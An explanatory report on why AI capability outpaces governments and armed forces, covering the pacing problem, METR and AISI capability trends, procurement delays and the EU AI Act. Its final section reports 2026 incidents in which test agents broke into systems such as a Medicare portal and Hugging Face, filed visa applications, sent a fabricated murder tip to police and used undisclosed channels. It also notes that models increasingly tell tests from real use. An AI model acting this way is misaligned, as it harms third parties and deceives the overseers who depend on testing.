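# Why AI development may outrun governments and armed forces, and how state-industry ties affect the gap

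## What does it mean for AI to outrun governments and armed forces?

In 2024 US senator Ed Markey introduced the AI Civil Rights Act, a bill to require a risk review before organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) in areas such as employment, housing and medicine. He reintroduced it in December 2025. Congress had still not voted on it when the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, described its progress. By then, AI companies had replaced their leading models several times since the bill was first introduced.

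Legal scholars call this kind of mismatch the pacing problem, meaning that a technology tends to change faster than the laws and institutions meant to govern it. Governments face it when they write rules for AI. Armed forces face it in two ways, because they need rules for their own use of AI and must also buy the systems, clear them for classified networks and train people to work with them. One stalled bill is weak evidence of the problem, since most bills in Congress never reach a vote and legislators may leave a proposal alone simply because they dislike it. Much of the disagreement about the pacing problem is about how to tell whether lawmakers dislike a proposal or want to act but cannot do so in time.

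### Frontier models and the companies that build them

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software, summarise an intelligence report and answer questions about chemistry, though its developer did not build it specifically for any of these tasks. Because developers keep releasing more capable models, a frontier model usually no longer counts as one two years later.

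Developers increasingly offer these models as agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps with little human direction. Given a goal, an agent may search files, write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. Agents are harder to oversee than chatbots because a person can read a chatbot's answer before acting on it, whereas an agent may have sent an email or changed a database before anyone looks.

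Private companies build the frontier models. The best-known developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all American, and they compete with Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Governments mostly buy or license models from these companies, so officials often depend on the developer to tell them what a new model can do.

AI is also a dual-use technology, with both civilian and military uses. A model that finds security flaws in a bank's software can also find them in an enemy's. Rules for the civilian product therefore affect the military one, and an army that wants the best model has to buy it in a market that mainly serves civilians.

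### Where the idea of a pacing problem comes from

Larry Downes wrote in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009) that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". Technology Liberation Front's *Three Short Responses to the Pacing Problem* (2018) repeats this line as a definition. Around the time Downes's book appeared, three professors at Arizona State University were running what they called the Pacing Project. The project led to a book, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), in which lawyers, ethicists and engineers describe the problem and propose remedies.

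Later writers usually cite Gary Marchant's claim, in his chapter *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, that technologies are developing faster and faster while legal institutions are, if anything, slowing down. He points to deadlocked legislatures, agency rulemaking slowed by procedure, and courts that take years. This leaves some problems under rules that no longer fit them and others under no rules at all.

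Andrew Askland's introduction to the book explains how law falls behind technology. Lawmakers write a rule for a technology as it exists at the time, and the technology then changes so that the rule's wording no longer fits. His example is privacy law. In one of Marchant's examples, the US Congress tied certain clean-air requirements to a particular ozone standard, in the same statute that orders the Environmental Protection Agency to update that standard periodically. Once the agency did so, literal enforcement would have been absurd. No unforeseen invention caused this problem, and a careful drafter could have avoided it, which suggests that slow or clumsy law has causes other than fast technology.

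Marchant supports the first half of the claim with exponential curves for computing power and DNA sequencing, and with rapid growth in internet connections and nanotechnology patents. This evidence shows that the technologies changed quickly, but not that legal problems multiplied at the same rate, since a chip with twice the power may raise no new legal question.

Governments may struggle to keep up with AI for reasons besides its speed. Marchant (2019), in *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that AI spans many industries and agencies' territories, and that several concerns about it, such as unemployment and biased algorithms, lie outside the health, safety and environmental risks that regulators traditionally handle. He expected no comprehensive regulation for some time, barring a disaster. The European Union passed a general AI law in 2024. The United States still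 has no clear federal policy, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and states such as Colorado and California have passed their own laws. Uncertainty makes regulation harder still. ITU's *Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for digital technologies, notes that even developers are very unsure about AI's future risks and uses.

### The Collingridge dilemma

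David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, made an earlier version of that last point in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He called it the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, society can still change it easily, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) quotes his description of the later stage: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

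*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, attributes the growing difficulty of controlling a technology to who gains and who loses from it. The benefits tend to be immediate and concrete, and go to particular people and firms. The harms tend to arrive late and be spread thinly across everyone. By the time the harms are clear, those who benefit have organised to defend the technology. Controlling it takes technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support, and a government can lose political support while keeping the other three.

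Speed makes the dilemma worse, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a technology's harms take three years to appear, and after eight years so many people depend on it that it becomes hard to change. Lawmakers then have five years in which they know enough to act and can still do so without great difficulty, so a law that takes four years to make arrives in time. If everything about the technology happens twice as fast, harms appear after a year and a half and dependence sets in after four years. Lawmakers then have only two and a half years, and a law that still takes four years to make arrives eighteen months too late.

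This is the favourable version, because it assumes that knowledge speeds up along with everything else. Some knowledge cannot, because it depends on waiting for a court case, a school year or a medical follow-up to finish. If the harms still took three years to show while dependence set in after four, the window between the two would be one year.

AI also keeps changing while regulators study it. Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali (2026) assert in *The Moral Check*, without measuring it, that developers have moved through several generations of models by the time anyone formally identifies a fault. If they are right, part of what regulators learn about one model is out of date before they can use it. Fast turnover could also help, though, because a customer who replaces models every few months is not stuck with any one of them. The contracts, data centres and working habits around the models are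 probably what become hard to change. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, draws a similar line at the point where other organisations have built their routines around a system and can no longer replace it without serious disruption.

Control is still possible. The *UCLA Law Review* article recalls that Americans put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up, and that the clean-up largely caught up. It worked because the harm was physical and of a known kind, and because the environment could tolerate the delay. Collingridge himself drew practical advice from his dilemma, though Genus and Stirling complain that the many people who cite it mostly skip the advice. He wanted societies to keep several technical options open, to prefer designs that tolerate mistakes, and to be wary of systems made of a few very large,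 specialised and expensive units, since those are the hardest to abandon.

### The steps of institutional lag

Institutional lag is the time between a change in technology and an institution's working response to it. A press release or strategy document does not count as a working response. In a chapter of the Arizona State book, David Rejeski complained about the interminable official process of identifying an issue, analysing it, recommending a response and implementing it. It helps to separate the decision from the recommendation and to add enforcement at the end. The resulting steps apply both to governments that write rules and to institutions that want to use AI.

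| Step | Writing rules for AI | Putting AI to use |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | A regulator learns that companies have begun to use a new kind of system | A commander or civil servant learns that a system could do part of the work |
| Understanding | Staff work out what it does and whom it could harm | Testers find out whether it works on the institution's own data |
| Deciding | Legislators or ministers choose a rule | Officials define a need and fund it |
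| Carrying out | An agency writes the detailed requirements | Buyers sign the contract, security staff approve the system, units train with it |
| Enforcing | Inspectors and courts act against breaches | Supervisors check that people use the system within its limits |

For an armed force, the middle of the right-hand column is what officials call acquisition, the process of defining a need, funding it, buying a system and fielding it.

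People who complain that government is slow seldom say which step is slow, but the remedy depends on it. Hiring more engineers would shorten the second step but would not help Markey's bill, which stopped at the third. Marchant recommends governing AI through voluntary codes and industry standards, which lawyers call soft law, because organisations can adopt and revise them quickly. He concedes that they are weak at the last step, since governments cannot directly enforce them.

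### The rule gap and the adoption gap

The two columns correspond to two different complaints about AI and the state. The rule gap is the part of institutional lag that concerns laws and oversight. It arises when people use AI before anyone has settled how they may use it. There may be no rule, an old rule whose application to AI is unclear, or a rule that now covers too much or too little. The adoption gap arises when AI exists but an institution cannot yet put it to work. Herrera similarly separates technical capability, the ability of organisations to absorb it and the capacity to govern it, and treats them as moving at different speeds. His framework is conceptual and he tests it on no data, but the distinction is useful because one gap can widen while the other narrows.

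Suppose a defence ministry wants its officers to use a new model for planning. Security approval takes 18 months, and writing the rules on which decisions may rest on the model's output and who answers for mistakes takes 24. If both processes start when the model appears, officers wait 18 months and then work for six months without settled rules. If the minister cuts approval to three months but the rules still take 24, the adoption gap shrinks by 15 months and the rule gap grows from six months to 21.

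The ministry could avoid this by forbidding any use until the rules exist, but officers would then wait 24 months, creating an adoption gap. The same delay can therefore count as either gap, depending on whether an institution permits uses it has not yet considered. An official who calls for the armed forces to "catch up" on AI may mean either gap, and may be asking to narrow one by widening the other. Most of the public evidence on these gaps in armed forces is American, and other countries buy weapons and supervise their militaries differently.

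### Four roles of the state

A state can deal with frontier developers as a customer, buying AI for its ministries and armed forces; as a regulator, setting and enforcing rules; as a promoter, helping domestic companies with subsidies, permits or trade policy; and as an investor, putting public money into them. It often plays several of these roles at once, through offices with different aims. A purchasing office wants a good model soon, while a regulator may want the same model held back for tests. Marchant noted in 2019 that governments hesitate to impede a new technology when they are competing intensely with other countries, so a state's interest in promoting its companies can delay regulation even when officials recognize and understand the risk.

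### The objection that governments choose not to act

The main objection to the idea of a pacing problem, made by Jones (2017) in *Does Technology Drive Law?*, is that it is a form of technological determinism. Determinism holds that technology advances independently of social and political forces, and that its advances then decide how society changes. Lawmakers who accept this view can only react to new technology. Jones argues that even the judgement that a technology is new is partly political. For example, at a 2016 workshop in Washington, industry representatives stressed that cars already had cruise control and could park themselves, while others talked about jobs, traffic and insurance. Everyone understood that if driverless cars were nothing new, they needed no new rules.

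Jones also compares the history of the printing press, cameras, computers, drones and the internet across cultures. If technology drove law, the same sequence should recur wherever a technology arrives: it strains the existing law, the law falls short, and lawmakers change it. She finds much more variety than that. This is good evidence that no technology dictates a particular legal response, but weaker evidence against the lag itself, since countries can respond differently and still all respond late.

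Ryan Calo, a law professor whom Jones treats as a leading defender of the view that some technologies are exceptional, makes a point close to hers in the Tech Policy Press interview *Ryan Calo Wants to Change the Relationship Between Law and Technology*. He says that technology confuses lawmakers by seeming inevitable when it is contingent, and that the perception of difference is what sets it apart. The pacing literature was also somewhat more aware of this than its critics suggest. Peter French's foreword to the Arizona State book describes institutions as "unable or unwilling" to match the pace of technology, and most of the argument is about which word applies.

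Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, objects on other grounds. He accepts that law moves slowly and thinks it should. In his view, general law on fraud, injury, contract and crime already covers most of what people do with AI, while hasty statutes freeze early designs and let large companies shape the rules. Adam Thierer, in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), also sees some good in the mismatch in speed, because it forces governments to rethink how they regulate. If Dickinson is right, we can't infer much about the size of the rule gap from the absence of an AI statute without checking whether older law already covers the conduct in question. His argument looks stronger for a company that sells a defective product than for an army that uses AI in secret, because a person injured by the army may never learn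 what happened and would struggle to bring a case.

Delays should follow different patterns depending on whether governments are unable or unwilling to keep up with AI. If the speed of AI development is the cause, delays should appear wherever the same models become available, even in countries whose governments want strict rules, and governments should be as slow to understand the technology and carry out decisions as they are to make them. If reluctance is the cause, delays should vary with politics and occur mainly when governments make decisions, and governments should act quickly when they want something from the technology.

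## How fast does AI change compared with laws, budgets and weapons programmes?

An 18-month delay matters much more if AI models improve twentyfold in that time than if they barely improve. Comparing the speed of AI with that of institutions therefore requires a measure of AI progress, but AI capability has no natural unit. The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models.

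### Measuring AI by the length of tasks

METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. For each agent, METR fits a curve that relates the human working time to the agent's chance of success. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The agent usually finishes them several times faster than the person would, so the horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can do, not how long it can run unattended.

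Results vary widely around the average. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and suspected that growth had sped up since 2024. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons. It put GPT-4, from 2023, at about three and a half minutes, GPT-5 at 214 minutes and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. By these estimates, the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024.

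Some of that speed came from the change of tasks. The old set gave doubling times of 165 and 109 days for the same two periods. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR considers the new set better, but the change shows how much the trend depends on the choice of tasks.

The measurements are weakest for the newest models. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. Doubling every human time would double every horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged, whereas errors concentrated in the long tasks would distort the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the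 12-hour figure literally. Her colleague David Rein calls the measurement "extremely noisy", as quoted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

Even a very large uncertainty about one model has only a modest effect on the estimated long-run rate, because one doubling more or less changes the average little over so long a period. Lee puts GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, at about 30 seconds. Getting from there to Opus 4.6's 12 hours takes about ten and a half doublings. Opus 4.6 was released a little over 38 months after ChatGPT, so the average doubling took about 3.6 months. Using the low end of the confidence interval instead of 12 hours gives about 4.1 months, and using the high end gives about 3.

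In May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Some capabilities still improve exponentially in the update, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for the newest doubling time in circulation, 3.6 months, and also relays that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week. Both figures are second-hand, though the doubling time fits the earlier readings.

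### Cyber tasks and Epoch's index

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, runs a similar exercise on hacking. It gives models tasks that involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in a target system, and reports the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend too. AISI doesn't know whether the two models started a faster trend or were a one-off jump.

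AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Without the cap, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon, so its figures understate what a determined attacker could get from the models. Only six of its tasks take eight hours or more, but dropping any single model from the data leaves the pre-Mythos doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated METR's doubling time at 80% success since late 2024, and got 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4 with it. Two organisations with different tasks and different token limits per attempt thus arrive at about the same rate, which supports a four-month doubling time better than either result alone. However, they share a method, and both test mainly software skills.

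The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines each model's scores on many tests into one number. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch found that the best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. In September 2026, it estimated that the best score had climbed at a fairly steady 14 points a year since September 2024.

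A steady climb in index points and exponential growth in time horizons are mostly the same progress measured on different scales. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, fourteen points a year would be 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months.

Progress may since have sped up again, at least at Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal work and found that Anthropic's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI helping with the research. Naam replies that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and he cites the economists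 Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily determine the cause because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. A four-month doubling time is therefore a reasonable working figure for the frontier since 2024, and seven months is a cautious one.

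### How long institutions take

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties begin in stages. Developers of general-purpose models have had obligations since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until August 2026. Duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to begin that month, but an amending law postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of these duties would have applied.

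US law requires the president to send Congress a budget by the first Monday in February each year, for the fiscal year that starts on 1 October, and the armed services start planning their share more than a year before that. An officer who finds a need that nobody has budgeted for can therefore wait about two years for new money, though buying with funds Congress has already approved can be much faster. Major weapons programmes take far longer. In its annual assessment of June 2025, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that the expected time from a programme's start to a first usable capability averaged almost 12 years.

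Security approval adds further delay for AI suppliers. The Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Newer suppliers say the military now brings them onto secret and top-secret networks in less than three months, compared with 18 months or more previously, according to Reuters reporting of May 2026 in Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*. The 18-month vetting and the three-month figure may not cover the same step, since a company can hold a facility clearance before its model is connected to a classified network. The three-month figure also comes from companies that have an interest in appearing ready.

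| Process | Start and end | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, adoption | Proposal (April 2021) to entry into force (August 2024) | 3 years 3 months |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Proposal to enforcement powers (August 2026) | 5 years 3 months |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Proposal to first duties (December 2027) | 6 years 7 months |
| EU AI Act, AI in regulated products | Proposal to first duties (August 2028) | 7 years 3 months |
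| US defence budget | First planning to start of the fiscal year | About 2 years |
| Major US weapons programme | Programme start to first usable capability | Almost 12 years on average |
| Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance | Start to end of vetting | 18 months |
| Newer AI suppliers | Joining classified networks | Under 3 months, by their own account |

Not all of these durations measure institutional lag. The Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, so the lag for chatbots and their successors should probably be measured from November 2022. That gives 44 months to the date on which the Commission could fine a developer. The time taken by security vetting can overstate how long agencies wait for a model. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon has had a version for national security work through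 Anthropic's partners, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Some users could evidently get the model without waiting for Anthropic to complete every approval itself.

### How much AI improves during a delay

If capability doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) during a delay of L months. Over an 18-month delay, the time horizon grows about 23-fold if it doubles every four months and about six-fold if it doubles every seven.

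| Delay | Growth if D is 7 months | Growth if D is 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 18 months | 6-fold | 23-fold |
| 24 months | 11-fold | 64-fold |

Most of the benefit of faster approval comes from shortening long delays. Cutting approval from 18 months to three reduces the growth during the wait from 23-fold to 1.7-fold. Cutting it further to one month, roughly the Pentagon's target for deploying new models after their release, only reduces the growth to 1.2-fold and leaves two fewer months to test the model.

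If the doubling time stays at four months, a regulator that always takes 18 months can fall further behind each year, measured in hours. Rules that officials start drafting when the best model has a one-hour horizon take effect when the best model has a horizon of about 23 hours. If officials start a year later, when the best model's horizon is eight hours, it will be about 180 hours by the time the rules take effect. The ratio is the same in both cases, but the gap grows from about 22 hours to more than 170.

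Growth during an institution's delay depends only on the delay divided by the doubling time (L/D), so if the doubling time shrinks, the delay has to shrink in proportion to stop that growth from increasing. With a doubling time of seven months, an 18-month delay allows six-fold growth. If the doubling time falls to four months, the institution has to cut its delay to about ten months to keep growth at six-fold, and few legislatures have become almost twice as fast in a couple of years.

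Whether the distance grows depends on the scale, though. On Epoch's index, an 18-month delay leaves a regulator about 21 points behind, slightly more than the step from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, and that distance is the same whenever the delay begins. Neither scale is the correct one. Hours suit someone who cares about how large a project an AI can take over, while the index has an arbitrary unit, and nobody has shown that ten points at the top matter as much as ten points lower down. Claiming that an institution with a fixed delay falls ever further behind therefore requires an argument about consequences as well as the curve, although a faster trend demands faster institutions on both scales.

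The calculation is also very sensitive to the doubling time, D, because D is in the exponent. METR's old and new task sets gave doubling times of 109 and 89 days, respectively, for the period since 2024. Over 18 months, the first implies growth of about 33-fold and the second about 73-fold. Changing only the test tasks therefore more than doubled the estimated growth.

The formula gives implausible results over long delays. Twelve years at a four-month doubling time is 36 doublings, which would turn a one-hour horizon into about 34 million years of human work. Growth will slow long before that. Nobody who specifies a weapons system today knows what AI will be able to do when the first unit arrives, so buyers need to be able to replace the software separately from the hardware.

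The delay often doesn't recur with every model, although the formula assumes it does. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic as a company, so Anthropic does not need another 18 months for each later model. The AI Act also covers future models without a new vote. In such cases, a newcomer misses the 23-fold growth only once. The delay recurs only where officials approve each model separately or write their rules around what current models can do. Officials who approve a model by name may also end up with a version that can do more than the one they tested. AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before.

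### Reliability and real work

A 50% success rate is a low standard for official work, and horizons are much shorter at 80%. Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about four hours on METR's chart, whereas its 50% horizon was at least 16. Two doublings separate those figures, so an institution that requires 80% would wait roughly eight months longer for the same capability. METR finds that horizons at both levels grow at similar rates, so a stricter standard delays a capability but does not slow the trend. A military planner might want 99%, but METR does not publish that figure because measuring it would take many more tasks. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote conservatively that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

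METR's tasks are tidier than most work because software can score them automatically and they rarely involve other people or scarce resources. This is one reason Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, concludes that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. METR accepts much of the criticism that its tasks are unrealistic, and tried to address it in its November update. According to Newsroom America, one new task required models to design tests of AI for METR's researchers, who judged none of the designs useful.

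Records from inside AI companies allow a more direct check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete its researchers' real tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that runs finished models. Naam calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He estimates that Epoch's index and METR's chart imply task lengths more than 30 times as long, and argues that the discrepancy is growing.

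Naam is persuasive about the level, but the evidence on the rate of progress is more mixed. In October, OpenAI's agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had on tasks half that length in March. The length of task they could handle at a success rate of around one in four therefore more than doubled in seven months. On Naam's reading, progress at an 80% success rate was much slower. Both can be true if agents' ability to do hard tasks some of the time is improving faster than their ability to do easy tasks dependably. Change would then look slow to a government that wants dependable help with casework, but fast to one that worries about hackers, who can keep trying until an attack works.

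### Capability and use

Even a perfect measure of capability would not measure risk, because harm also depends on who uses a model, for what purpose, and what obstacles they face. AISI ran its simulated attacks on small networks with no active defenders, and says it cannot tell from the results how well the same skills would work against defended systems.

Firms take up AI far more slowly than developers improve it. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, as measured by the same Census Bureau question, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026. If time horizons doubled every four months, they would have quadrupled over that period, while the share of firms grew by about a fifth. The comparison is a little unfair, because a share cannot pass 100% and so cannot keep doubling. Individuals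 have also taken up AI faster than firms. Bengio and colleagues count at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems, and find that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did.

For rules about hiring, lending or medical advice, adoption is probably a better guide than capability to how quickly laws must change, because AI does not affect job applicants until employers use it. Legislators therefore have more time than the pace of capability gains implies. They have much less time to deal with cyberattacks, because a few capable users can do serious damage long before most firms adopt AI.

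## Why do governments make rules for AI late?

Governments can only make rules about risks they know of, and the companies that build AI systems usually know first. OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals record what their agents do during training and tests, but officials have no routine access to those records. A series of incidents with AI agents in 2026 made it possible to measure how long this information takes to reach a government.

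### The 2026 agent incidents

In June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI agent, assigned to research medical spending, got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. According to official emails and messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the break-in happened on 18 June in the United States, and OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email a day and a half later, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach on 19 September.

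In total, 93 days passed before news of the break-in reached the Prime Minister's office. OpenAI took up to 55 days to discover what its agent had done and at least another 29 to tell anyone in the Australian government, and the news took nine more to move through the government. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the 29 days to a parliamentary inquiry by saying the company wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also said that staff had seen a technical problem and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. A duty to report at once would have removed most of the 29-day delay, but it could not have shortened the 55 days when OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done.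 Kwon agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without the email.

The nine days inside the government had more ordinary causes. Services Australia rated the incident as low impact, and a note to the minister said it had no regulatory implications. A security official planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement, so both sides wanted to control when the public heard. The incident has since strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law, which it hopes to introduce in 2027.

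Discovery was much faster when the victim noticed the attack. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

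Most of the other discoveries followed from this one. OpenAI found the Australian breaches while reviewing its training incidents after the Hugging Face attack (*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, The Straits Times, 2026). Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs (Fortune, 2026) and announced on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. It had missed a break-in from January, which it disclosed in September (*Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, SecurityWeek). Anthropic found the overlooked records while gathering material for METR, which had agreed to investigate the incidents independently (*Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout*, PYMNTS). The company had therefore held evidence of that break-in for at least six months.

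In October Anthropic reported some less serious cases. A test model had submitted one US visa application in May and 19 more in August through a public form on the State Department's website, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. Another model made up a tip about an unsolved murder and sent it to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to the police account in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026). The company contacted the State Department a day later.

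| Incident | When it happened | When the developer discovered it | When the developer disclosed it | Discovery delay | Disclosure delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Up to 55 days | At least 29 days |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | About a week | 1 day |
| False murder tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 72 days | 9 days |
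| Visa applications | May and August | Late September | 8 October | One to four months | Under three weeks |

In all four cases the developer took longer to discover the incident than to disclose it. Actual discovery delays are probably longer, because the table includes only incidents that somebody eventually found. Disclosure can also be incomplete. According to PYMNTS, independent investigators later found that OpenAI's agents had communicated through more than ten websites that the company had not disclosed.

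Officials sometimes had the evidence without recognizing it. After Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip, they found it in their own records, marked as spam, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The visa applications had likewise gone to the State Department's own website. A clerk can't tell from a false tip or an unfinished application that an AI agent wrote it, and only the developer could connect the form with the test that produced it.

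These delays can shrink. OpenAI now monitors its training runs in real time, and Kwon said this let it tell the government of New South Wales about another break-in within 48 hours. This is a single case reported by the company itself, but it suggests that the delay in discovery came partly from how little the companies had been monitoring.

### Skilled staff

Access to the records would help only officials who could interpret them. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million for closer review and used its own models to work out what had happened, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. In the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 processors on a similar search, Information Age reported. Few regulators have budgets or computers on that scale.

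Governments also struggle to hire people with AI expertise. The main US federal pay scale had a maximum of about $195,000 a year in 2025, although some agencies may pay specialists more. OpenAI and Anthropic have advertised research posts at well over $300,000, excluding shares. Engineers who could check a developer's explanations can therefore usually earn more by working for the developer. Officials who lack such engineers have to ask the companies. House Democrats said the AI commission they set up in December 2025 would "develop policy expertise in partnership" with AI companies and others (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*).

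It is hard to say how much the shortage delays rules, because nobody has compared well-staffed and badly staffed regulators facing the same problem. The UK's AISI shows that a government can build a capable technical team. In the Medicare case, Australia already had an AI Safety Institute, but Services Australia hadn't contacted it. When the minister's office asked about this on day nine, the agency's security chief offered to "circle back with them next week".

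### The evidence dilemma

Even with enough staff and a candid company, officials may not know enough, because nobody does. In what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma, AI systems gain capabilities quickly, while evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early may entrench a rule that doesn't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. This resembles Collingridge's dilemma but adds that an early rule can itself do lasting damage.

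Testing before release, which should ease the dilemma by producing evidence before anyone can be hurt, has become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability can escape notice until after release. In the agent incidents, testing itself led to harm when agents reached real systems from training or evaluation runs. A rule that applies only once a company puts a model on sale would not have covered the OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal, which the company had never released.

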